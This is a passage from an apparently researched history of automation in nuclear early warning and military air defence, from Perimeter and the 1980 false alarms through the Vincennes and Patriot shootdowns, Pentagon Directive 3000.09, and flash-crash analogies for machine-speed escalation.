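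In each of these cases, people could check the warning against something else, such as raw sensor data or their own expectations of what an attack would look like. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is right. If such a system merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, a duty officer might have nothing to check it against.

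### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike on Moscow might kill everyone with authority to order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, a semi-automatic command system that entered service in the mid-1980s. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was meant to work. In a crisis, the leadership would give advance permission for a launch. If sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the leaders could no longer communicate, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to missiles across the country.

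People therefore had to decide both whether to activate the system and whether to launch the command rockets. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Still, the officers in the bunker would have had little basis for an independent judgement, because they would have had to decide on a launch only after losing contact with anyone who might know more. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, disliked leaving launch orders to so few people with so much automation.

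Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, thought it made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could activate the system and wait, confident that the country could retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to fire before the missiles landed. If Yarynich was right, automating part of the retaliation gave people more time to decide. But Perimeter could not deter the United States, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

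### Are such accidents normal?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of why complex systems fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, he identified two properties that make serious accidents likely. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can easily pause the process or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely brings down the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff were, and he called such failures normal accidents.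 Extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding parts that could interact.

In June 1980, a routine check of the communication lines produced false attack warnings because the test messages had the same format as real ones. The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, a call among senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference's standard procedures included preparing the Pacific commander's airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

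Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity companies, which did dangerous work with remarkably few disasters. They attributed this to constant training, backup people and equipment, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior staff act when they saw a problem. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Their work became known as high reliability theory.

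The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. This should have been an easy case for high reliability theory, since the forces had ample money, strict discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accidental war. Sagan still found many close calls. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon. They reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. In 1979, simulated data again got into a live warning system.

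Another of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's point about safety devices. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from Thule with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the aircraft had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time. They could have mistaken this for a Soviet attack, with no crew left to report that it was an accident.

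Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow and argued that the armed forces tended to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the system's design. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed organisations could avoid all failures. No false alarm has caused a nuclear war, and the crews of 1979 and 1980 corrected each mistake, as the Berkeley researchers would have hoped. Near misses cannot settle the dispute, because each involves both an error and a recovery, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

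The repairs after 1980 suggest that organisations can make a system safer by making its response to warnings less automatic. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Afterwards he usually had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors first. NORAD also changed its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings. These changes dealt with particular faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false reports had not stopped.

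### Why an accurate alarm is usually wrong

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. The following numbers illustrate this and are not estimates for any real system.

Suppose a nuclear attack happens on one day in 36,500, or about once a century. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over a century it will produce about 365 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 365), or about 0.27 per cent.

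Suppose that an independent sensor checks each alarm, confirming 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirming 1 per cent of false alarms. One such check leaves about 3.65 of the 365 false alarms and raises the chance that a confirmed alarm is real to about 21 per cent. A hurried check may be less accurate, and the table assumes that it wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false alarms.

| Checking that time allows | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
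|---|---|
| None | 0.27% |
| One hurried check | 1.3% |
| One full check | 21% |
| Two full checks | 96% |

A system that had to respond before anyone could check would therefore be wrong in about 369 of 370 cases. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but real checks may fail together. In June 1980 several command posts received false data from the same NORAD equipment, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence of an attack.

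The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In a severe crisis, someone might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 100, and the same unchecked alarm would then have a 50 per cent chance of being real. Officers would be right to take it more seriously, so a false alarm is also more dangerous in a crisis than on a quiet day.

Warning crews had plenty of practice with false alarms. In 1979, by Senators Hart and Goldwater's count, they held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America and well over a thousand routine ones. Frequent false alarms can make people complacent. The senators praised the crews for rejecting the bad data of June 1980, but asked whether they could have recognised a real attack if one had followed.

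### Strategic Computing

In October 1983, a month after Petrov's false alarm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the American armed forces, published a plan for a ten-year programme called Strategic Computing. It was the first large military programme built around AI. The standard history, *Strategic Computing* (2002) by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts its cost at about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA hoped to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It planned to develop faster chips and computers, use them to run better AI software, and test the results in three military applications:

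- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could find its own way across country.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would monitor the aircraft, assess threats and suggest tactics.
- For the Navy, a battle management system that would help commanders follow events and plan their response.

Fear of a rival again helped to start the programme. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, and DARPA's supporters used it to persuade Congress. As with the missile gap, the rival turned out to be weaker than feared. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without producing the machines its planners had promised.

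The results were mixed. In 1985 the land vehicle, a large eight-wheeled box full of computers, drove about a kilometre along a road at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour, but its vision system still made mistakes because of shadows and changes in the light. The pilot's associate worked in flight simulators and never entered service. The Navy's project came closest to everyday use. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, one of its programs tracked the readiness of ships and suggested replacements when one became unavailable, which saved the staff hours of work. The programme also paid for advances in parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem together.

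Roland and Shiman judged that Strategic Computing failed to achieve machine intelligence, although parts of it succeeded. The plan assumed that chips, software and applications would advance together, so that each could use the others' results. They did not advance together, and the land vehicle's builders had to work with whatever computers they could get. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready for so large an investment and cut its funding sharply. DARPA turned to high-performance computing, where progress was easier to measure, and by 1993 Strategic Computing no longer existed as a separate programme.

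### Could anyone trust the software?

Critics had objected to the plan from the start. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, members of a new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, published an assessment of it. DARPA had argued that war was becoming too fast and complicated for people to manage without intelligent machines. It had even suggested in the plan that a defence against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost completely on automated systems, while admitting that conditions would be very unpredictable. The three critics thought this unpredictability was a reason not to rely on the machines. Programmers can prepare software only for situations they have imagined, and a crisis is likely to include ones they have not. The critics also feared that leaders would trust the technology too much, and that faster automated weapons would create a need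 for still faster ones.

David Parnas, a leading software engineer, made the most detailed case in 1985. He had long worked for the US Navy and did not object to military research. That year he joined a panel advising on the computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, but resigned within weeks. He explained why in a series of short essays, "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems".

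Parnas began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it can almost certainly carry 15. A program that handles 10 missiles and 20 missiles correctly may still fail at 16, because a small change in the input can make it run entirely different code. Engineers therefore cannot test a few cases and safely assume that the ones in between will work, and they cannot test every case either. A program with only 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion possible combinations, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

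Parnas argued that large programs become dependable because people use them, discover errors and correct them. A missile defence could not be tested and corrected this way. Its designers would not know exactly what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like, and the enemy would be attacking the sensors and communications it depended on. No exercise could reproduce a full nuclear attack, and the real one would be over before a programmer could fix anything. He did not think AI would help, since its programs relied on rules of thumb that were especially hard to understand and predict.

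The Eastport group, the panel from which Parnas had resigned, reported at the end of 1985 that the project's software was feasible if designers avoided one huge, tightly coordinated program. It recommended many battle stations that could work almost independently. Engineers could then test one station thoroughly, and if some stations failed, the rest would keep working. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's best-known operating system, told Congress that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software. Supporters did not claim that it would be perfect, but pointed out that even an imperfect defence might discourage an attack by making its success uncertain.

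The Eastport design was better than a single central program and more in line with Perrow's theory. But stations running the same software would share its mistakes, and Parnas replied that the stations would still need to exchange data to track warheads and tell them apart from decoys. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with him and saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

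Parnas's argument is strongest for systems like this one, which have to work the first time. It applies less to a weapon that an army uses every week, because its users can find and correct errors, though people may die in the process. Some of what the users learn can also become outdated if an opponent changes tactics.

### What the programme's end shows

Strategic Computing shows that a military AI programme can be stopped once it has begun. It had a billion dollars, influential supporters and a foreign rival, yet it ended within a decade. DARPA's managers played a large part in ending it, mainly because they were disappointed with the technology. Critics' warnings about safety seem to have mattered much less.

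The programme was also easier to stop than most because almost nothing it built had entered service, so no army units depended on it and no opponent had a matching system. This fits the pattern of older weapons programmes, which governments often stopped during research but seldom after deployment. Missile defence, which had its own organisation and far more money, lasted longer. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up the plan for a shield in space, but it renamed the organisation and directed more of its work towards defence against shorter-range missiles.

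The research behind Strategic Computing also continued. Carnegie Mellon University, which had worked on vision for the land vehicle, kept developing self-driving vehicles, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a journey across the United States. DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 with a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert.

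## Automated air defence and the first armed robots, 1988 to 2012

Air defence was one of the first areas in which computers helped to decide whether to fire on people. A missile can hit a ship within a minute or two of appearing on radar, so engineers automated as much of the detection, tracking and shooting as they could. Such systems have killed the wrong people through errors by both crews and computers. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate computer data about an airliner and shot it down. In 2003 the computers of the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified a friendly jet as a missile and later reported another missile that did not exist, and the crews trusted them.

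### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once, display them on screens and guide missiles to them. Aegis could also automate much of the firing sequence, but that day the captain, Will Rogers, decided whether to fire.

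According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's radar picked up the plane 47 nautical miles away, soon after take-off. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the crew at first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". A sailor then queried its transponder, a device that sends back a code, and received one used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The sailor had aimed the query at the area of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the plane as it flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew entered the plane into the system as an F-14.

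The large screens in front of Rogers showed the plane's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller consoles, and operators had to compare readings taken at different times to tell whether the plane was climbing. Shortly before the ship fired, one operator began reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the plane climbing.

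Rogers had about four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time directing the gun battle. He had permission to shoot at 20 nautical miles but held off because the plane was not giving off the radar signals he expected from a fighter. The crew sent warnings on two emergency radio frequencies and got no answer. When the plane was about nine miles away, with less than a minute left to decide, he turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later and killed all 290 people aboard.

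The investigators blamed the false report of a descent on stress, which they thought had made the operator so sure he was watching an attack that his mind rejected the numbers that did not fit. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes another possible cause. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner. Whatever the cause, the display made mistakes more likely because it had no indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued for one in the mid-1970s, but his managers rejected the idea.

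After the accident, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into a similar indicator for the large screens. The regional commander, General George Crist, ordered a correction to guidance instructing crews to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also promised psychological tests for Aegis operators. He and Crowe said Iran bore much of the responsibility, and the Navy disciplined nobody.

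The Vincennes accident was also connected to an earlier disaster. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark, whose crew did not fire back, and 37 sailors died. The Navy then reminded commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before they could fire. This made another loss like the Stark's less likely, but made a mistaken attack on a harmless aircraft more likely. Unless crews get better information, a rule that reduces one of these errors will usually increase the other.

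### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an unusually candid history of how the automatic mode came into normal use. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot, with some interruptions, since the late 1970s.

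Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost anything approaching would be a warhead. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army reversed this in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for people to work through every step of an engagement. It was proud of the results and kept using automatic mode after the war. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

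On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, attributes the mistake to very broad classification criteria, which covered such missiles worldwide. The operators saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them. The Tornado's transponder had failed, so the jet did not answer their query, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

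The crew was newly trained and had little outside help. FlightGlobal reported that some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The UK Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's list of contributing factors, which includes the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's isolation.

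Commanders responded with a safeguard that contributed to the next accident. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before a missile was launched. In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the system fired automatically once a launcher was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. The crew had no separate step for approving the shot, although an Army board later thought the officer could have stopped the interceptor in flight.

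Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but killed no one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot did its main job well in 2003, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably stopping every one. But friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were scanning the sky, and the board estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If there were two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce both shootdowns. As with the nuclear warning systems, a small error rate can be dangerous when real attacks are rare.

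The board recommended better identification equipment, better links between air defence systems and more control for the operators. The Air Force had already taken a more drastic step after the second shootdown, when it removed the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. This did little harm because no more missiles came, but it could lead to many deaths in a heavier attack. In 1991 a software timing error had stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

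The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley found this useful but insufficient, because training was not much longer than before and crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, operators still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the test script.

Ding traces both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to decisions that officials and contractors made years earlier. Under the usual procurement method, known as the waterfall, the Pentagon settles its requirements first, a contractor builds the software, and users try it near the end. By then a confusing screen or a poor classification rule is expensive to change. This is Collingridge's problem of timing within a single programme. Ding's cases are all American and each accident had several overlapping causes, so they cannot show that consulting users earlier would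 have prevented the accidents. The evidence is strongest for Patriot, because tests had already shown that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and nobody had fixed the problem or taught the crews about it.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias helps to explain the Patriot shootdowns. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, and they lacked the time and skill to check it. Automation bias explains the Vincennes shootdown less well, because the ship's computer gave correct altitude readings. The officer advising Rogers relied on his colleagues instead, and told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything".

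People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

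People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected whether people changed their minds.

This suggests that a short course might make operators confident in a system before they learn when to doubt it, which is close to Hawley's complaint about Patriot training. However, the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment can therefore show that knowledge affects trust, but not how often a trained crew would accept a false alarm in combat.

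### How people lose control gradually

Even a good safety rule can fail if people gradually stop following it. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar, called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of an accident over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a radar plane monitoring the area had known about the helicopters.

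Snook found a set of local habits that no one had considered together. The rules required fighters to check the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but the Army's helicopters often went in earlier. The helicopter crews used a different radio frequency from the fighters and did not know that they had to change one of their transponder codes inside the zone. The controllers on the radar plane were unsure who was responsible for the helicopters. The F-15 pilots flew past for a quick look and mistook the Black Hawks for Russian-made Hinds.

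Each habit had made someone's work easier and caused no disaster in about three years. Because the groups rarely depended on each other directly, they did not discover how far they had moved from the written plan. When they met, each expected the others to be following it. The pilots identified their targets by eye and no autonomous weapon took part, but crews could drift in the same way from a rule that a person must check every target. If hundreds of checks find nothing, a busy crew may start to skip them.

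Patriot's automatic mode is only partly an example of drift, because the Army moved away from its original guidance openly, after a war that seemed to justify the change. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts described a broader version of this process. They examined 28 air defence systems from several countries and accidents including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. They concluded that decades of small technical improvements had changed the operator's job from controlling a weapon to supervising one, often without the knowledge or time to question it. Governments had never debated whether this was acceptable. Each upgrade addressed a practical problem, usually a faster missile, and together the upgrades made a very limited human role seem normal.

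Bode and Watts argued that an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around it and be able to challenge its choices. This standard is stricter than a rule that someone must be present. Hawley observed that the Army could claim "positive human control" over Patriot when there was little more than a person sitting at the console.

Bode and Watts worked from public information about systems and accidents, which is better evidence of what a weapon can do than of how crews use it every day. The narrowing of human control is also reversible. The Air Force took back control of Patriot within days of the second shootdown, but by moving the decision to a different headquarters rather than giving the operators more time.

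### Armed robots that were cancelled

If automation advanced whatever the risks, armed forces should seldom have given up autonomous or robotic weapons. The United States withdrew or cancelled several.

| Weapon | Purpose | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Fly up to about 450 km and search for an enemy ship | More than $1 million per missile | The Navy withdrew it in the early 1990s |
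| Tacit Rainbow | Circle over an area and dive on enemy radars | Repeated overruns during about nine years of development | The Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 |
| LOCAAS (Low Cost Autonomous Attack System) | Search for vehicles with a laser sensor and attack them | Planned price of about $30,000 each | The Air Force dropped it in the 2000s, before production |
| Armed robots of Future Combat Systems | Carry guns and missiles alongside soldiers | About $18 billion for the whole programme, which also included crewed vehicles and networks | The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009, and the Army dropped the last armed robot in 2011 |

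Fear of accidents mattered most for the Tomahawk. The missile took about half an hour to fly its full range, and in that time the target could leave and a merchant ship could take its place. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that this made naval officers reluctant to use it. They also did not want to waste an expensive missile on empty sea. The missile was withdrawn partly because of this caution and partly because the collapse of the Soviet Union removed the fleet it was meant to fight.

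Tacit Rainbow's main problems were money and disappointing tests, and the end of the Cold War made it easier to cut. Israel put a similar weapon, the Harpy, into service and exported it to several countries, including China. The reasons for dropping LOCAAS are harder to separate. It competed with other weapons for money, but some officers also disliked letting a munition choose its own target, and its developers added a data link so that a person could intervene.

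Future Combat Systems was an Army plan to replace heavy armour with lighter vehicles, sensors and robots connected by a network. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended its vehicle programme because he thought the designs ignored what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The robots were dropped because the larger plan had become too expensive and outdated. Dropping them is weak evidence of restraint towards autonomous weapons, both for that reason and because the Army intended a soldier to approve their shots.

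Those involved in a smaller project were more concerned about accidents. In 2007 the Army sent three remotely controlled robots armed with machine guns, known as SWORDS, to Iraq, where they never fired in combat. The following year an Army official said that a robot's gun had moved when it was not supposed to, and news reports turned this into a story about robots aiming at American soldiers in Iraq. The Army and the manufacturer explained that the faults had occurred in earlier tests. The official had mainly been warning that one serious accident could set armed robots back by ten or twenty years, a risk that can make even a technology's supporters cautious.

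Military culture is harder to identify as a cause because officers rarely give it as a reason. The clearest candidate came after this period, in 2016, when the Navy turned a planned carrier drone with a strike role into a refuelling tanker. Critics suspected that naval aviators were protecting their own work, while the Navy pointed to a real shortage of tankers. The decision is consistent with Hughes's argument that armed forces resist technologies that do not fit their existing careers, but the shortage could also explain it.

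Money and changing military needs explain more of these cancellations than fear of accidents does. Most of the weapons, like those in the older abandoned programmes, were cancelled before they entered service. The Tomahawk is an exception, but the Navy gave it up only after its main opponent had gone. When American officials began to worry about China's fleet, the United States returned to long-range anti-ship missiles that can find targets with their own sensors. These cases count against the idea that automated weapons always advance, but they do not show that armed forces will give them up while a capable rival keeps them.

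### The 2012 directive

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons. Its stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Officials have deliberately left "appropriate" flexible.

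Several of the rules deal with problems like those of the Vincennes and Patriot. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and displays. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

The directive also requires an extra review for some autonomous weapons, in which three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets chosen by an operator are generally exempt. So are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, unless they select people as targets. This second exemption covers much of what Aegis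 and Patriot do, so systems like those in the best-known accidents can avoid the directive's most demanding check, though they must still meet its other standards. A practical reason for the exemption is that people may be too slow to stop the attacks these systems face.

A revision that took effect on 25 January 2023 kept the basic approach, updated the list of officials who conduct the review and created a working group to support them. Weapons that use AI must now follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and operators must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again. The revision also added an exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment. Horowitz, who had run the automation bias experiment with Kahn, led the Pentagon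 office responsible for the policy.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, to report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, and to disclose any waiver of the review. These laws make it harder to weaken the policy quietly, but the Pentagon still decides whether to approve a weapon. The directive also does not cover software that only recommends targets, the kind of system that became part of the debate over the 2026 strike on Minab.

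The 2023 version was still in force in the spring of 2026, and there is no public sign that it has been replaced since. The revised US targeting doctrine of 2026 is a separate document. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, because people still disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon.

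## The theory of escalation at machine speed, 2010 to 2020

The Vincennes and Patriot accidents each involved automated weapons on only one side. In the 2010s analysts began to ask what would happen if two hostile automated forces reacted to each other. Their usual example came from the American stock market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The company's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the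 price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began rapidly reselling them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' finding that in 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program set its selling rate according to trading volume, so heavy trading among other firms could make it sell faster.

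The futures fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and almost all the offers to buy disappeared. At 2.45 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. Many shares kept falling for several more minutes, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before ending the day 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

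Researchers still disagree about what caused the flash crash. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not start it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

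### Why analysts compared it to war

The crash interested military analysts because it happened without any program malfunctioning. The fund's program sold as instructed, and the trading firms' programs sold off contracts the firms did not want to hold. The damage came from the programs' interaction, which nobody had tested because competing firms do not share their code, and rival armed forces share even less. People were supervising the market, but most of the fall was over before they could work out what was happening. Analysts began to use the term "flash war" for fighting that starts or grows through automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can intervene.

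The stock market, however, had an exchange that could halt trading for everyone at once, and regulators extended this power after the crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new rules that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre pointed out that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Even if two armies agreed to a pause, either could use it to reload or to attack.

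Traders also have more interests in common than enemies do. Some cheat, as Sarao did, but nearly all need the market to keep working, whereas an enemy may try to make the other side's system fail. Market losses are also easier to reverse. Share prices rose again because buyers thought the companies were worth more, and the exchanges could cancel bad trades, but nobody can cancel an attack that has sunk a ship.

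For these reasons a flash war would be harder to stop than a flash crash, but it might also be much rarer. Trading programs interact millions of times a day, so even an unlikely combination will eventually occur. Scharre notes that on one day in August 2015 the new safeguards halted trading more than 1,000 times. Opposing weapons seldom meet in peacetime, and armed forces rarely let them fire. The flash crash is good evidence that competing programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, but it is little help in estimating how often weapons would do so.

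### The flash war argument

Altmann and Sauer (2017) made the argument most fully in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Altmann is a physicist and Sauer a political scientist, and both belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. They imagined a severe crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of drones that coordinate with each other, at close range. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second or risk being destroyed. Its software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or an abrupt turn for the start of an attack. If one swarm fires because of such a mistake, the other responds because it is now under real attack.

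Altmann and Sauer thought the result of a meeting between two fully autonomous swarms would be unpredictable, because engineers could not test for it beforehand and the enemy could change its software the night before. The missile defence that Parnas criticised had the same problem.

Altmann and Sauer also thought that swarms would make deliberate attacks more tempting. Drones put no pilots at risk, they may be cheap, and a large number arriving from many directions is hard to stop. A swarm could damage the antennas and sensors that a nuclear force depends on. Even if such an attack were unlikely to succeed, a government that feared one might put its nuclear forces on alert sooner. They limited the claim about runaway escalation to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons, though a country using drones against an enemy without them may still do great harm.

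Scharre was more concerned with how much damage one side's weapons could do before a person corrected them. He compared two weapons that home in on radar. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to fire it at a known or likely radar. If it hits the wrong target, the pilot can avoid firing any more. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. An autonomous drone with several missiles would be more dangerous than either, since it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired every missile.

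The same fault could affect every copy of a weapon. Scharre argued that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment, because they differ from one another, but a thousand drones with identical software might. Soldiers can also share a mistake, as Patriot crews did when the Army taught them all to trust the same software, but some will usually hesitate or ask questions. In 2003 the Patriot crews and their commanders could at least stop after each wrong shot.

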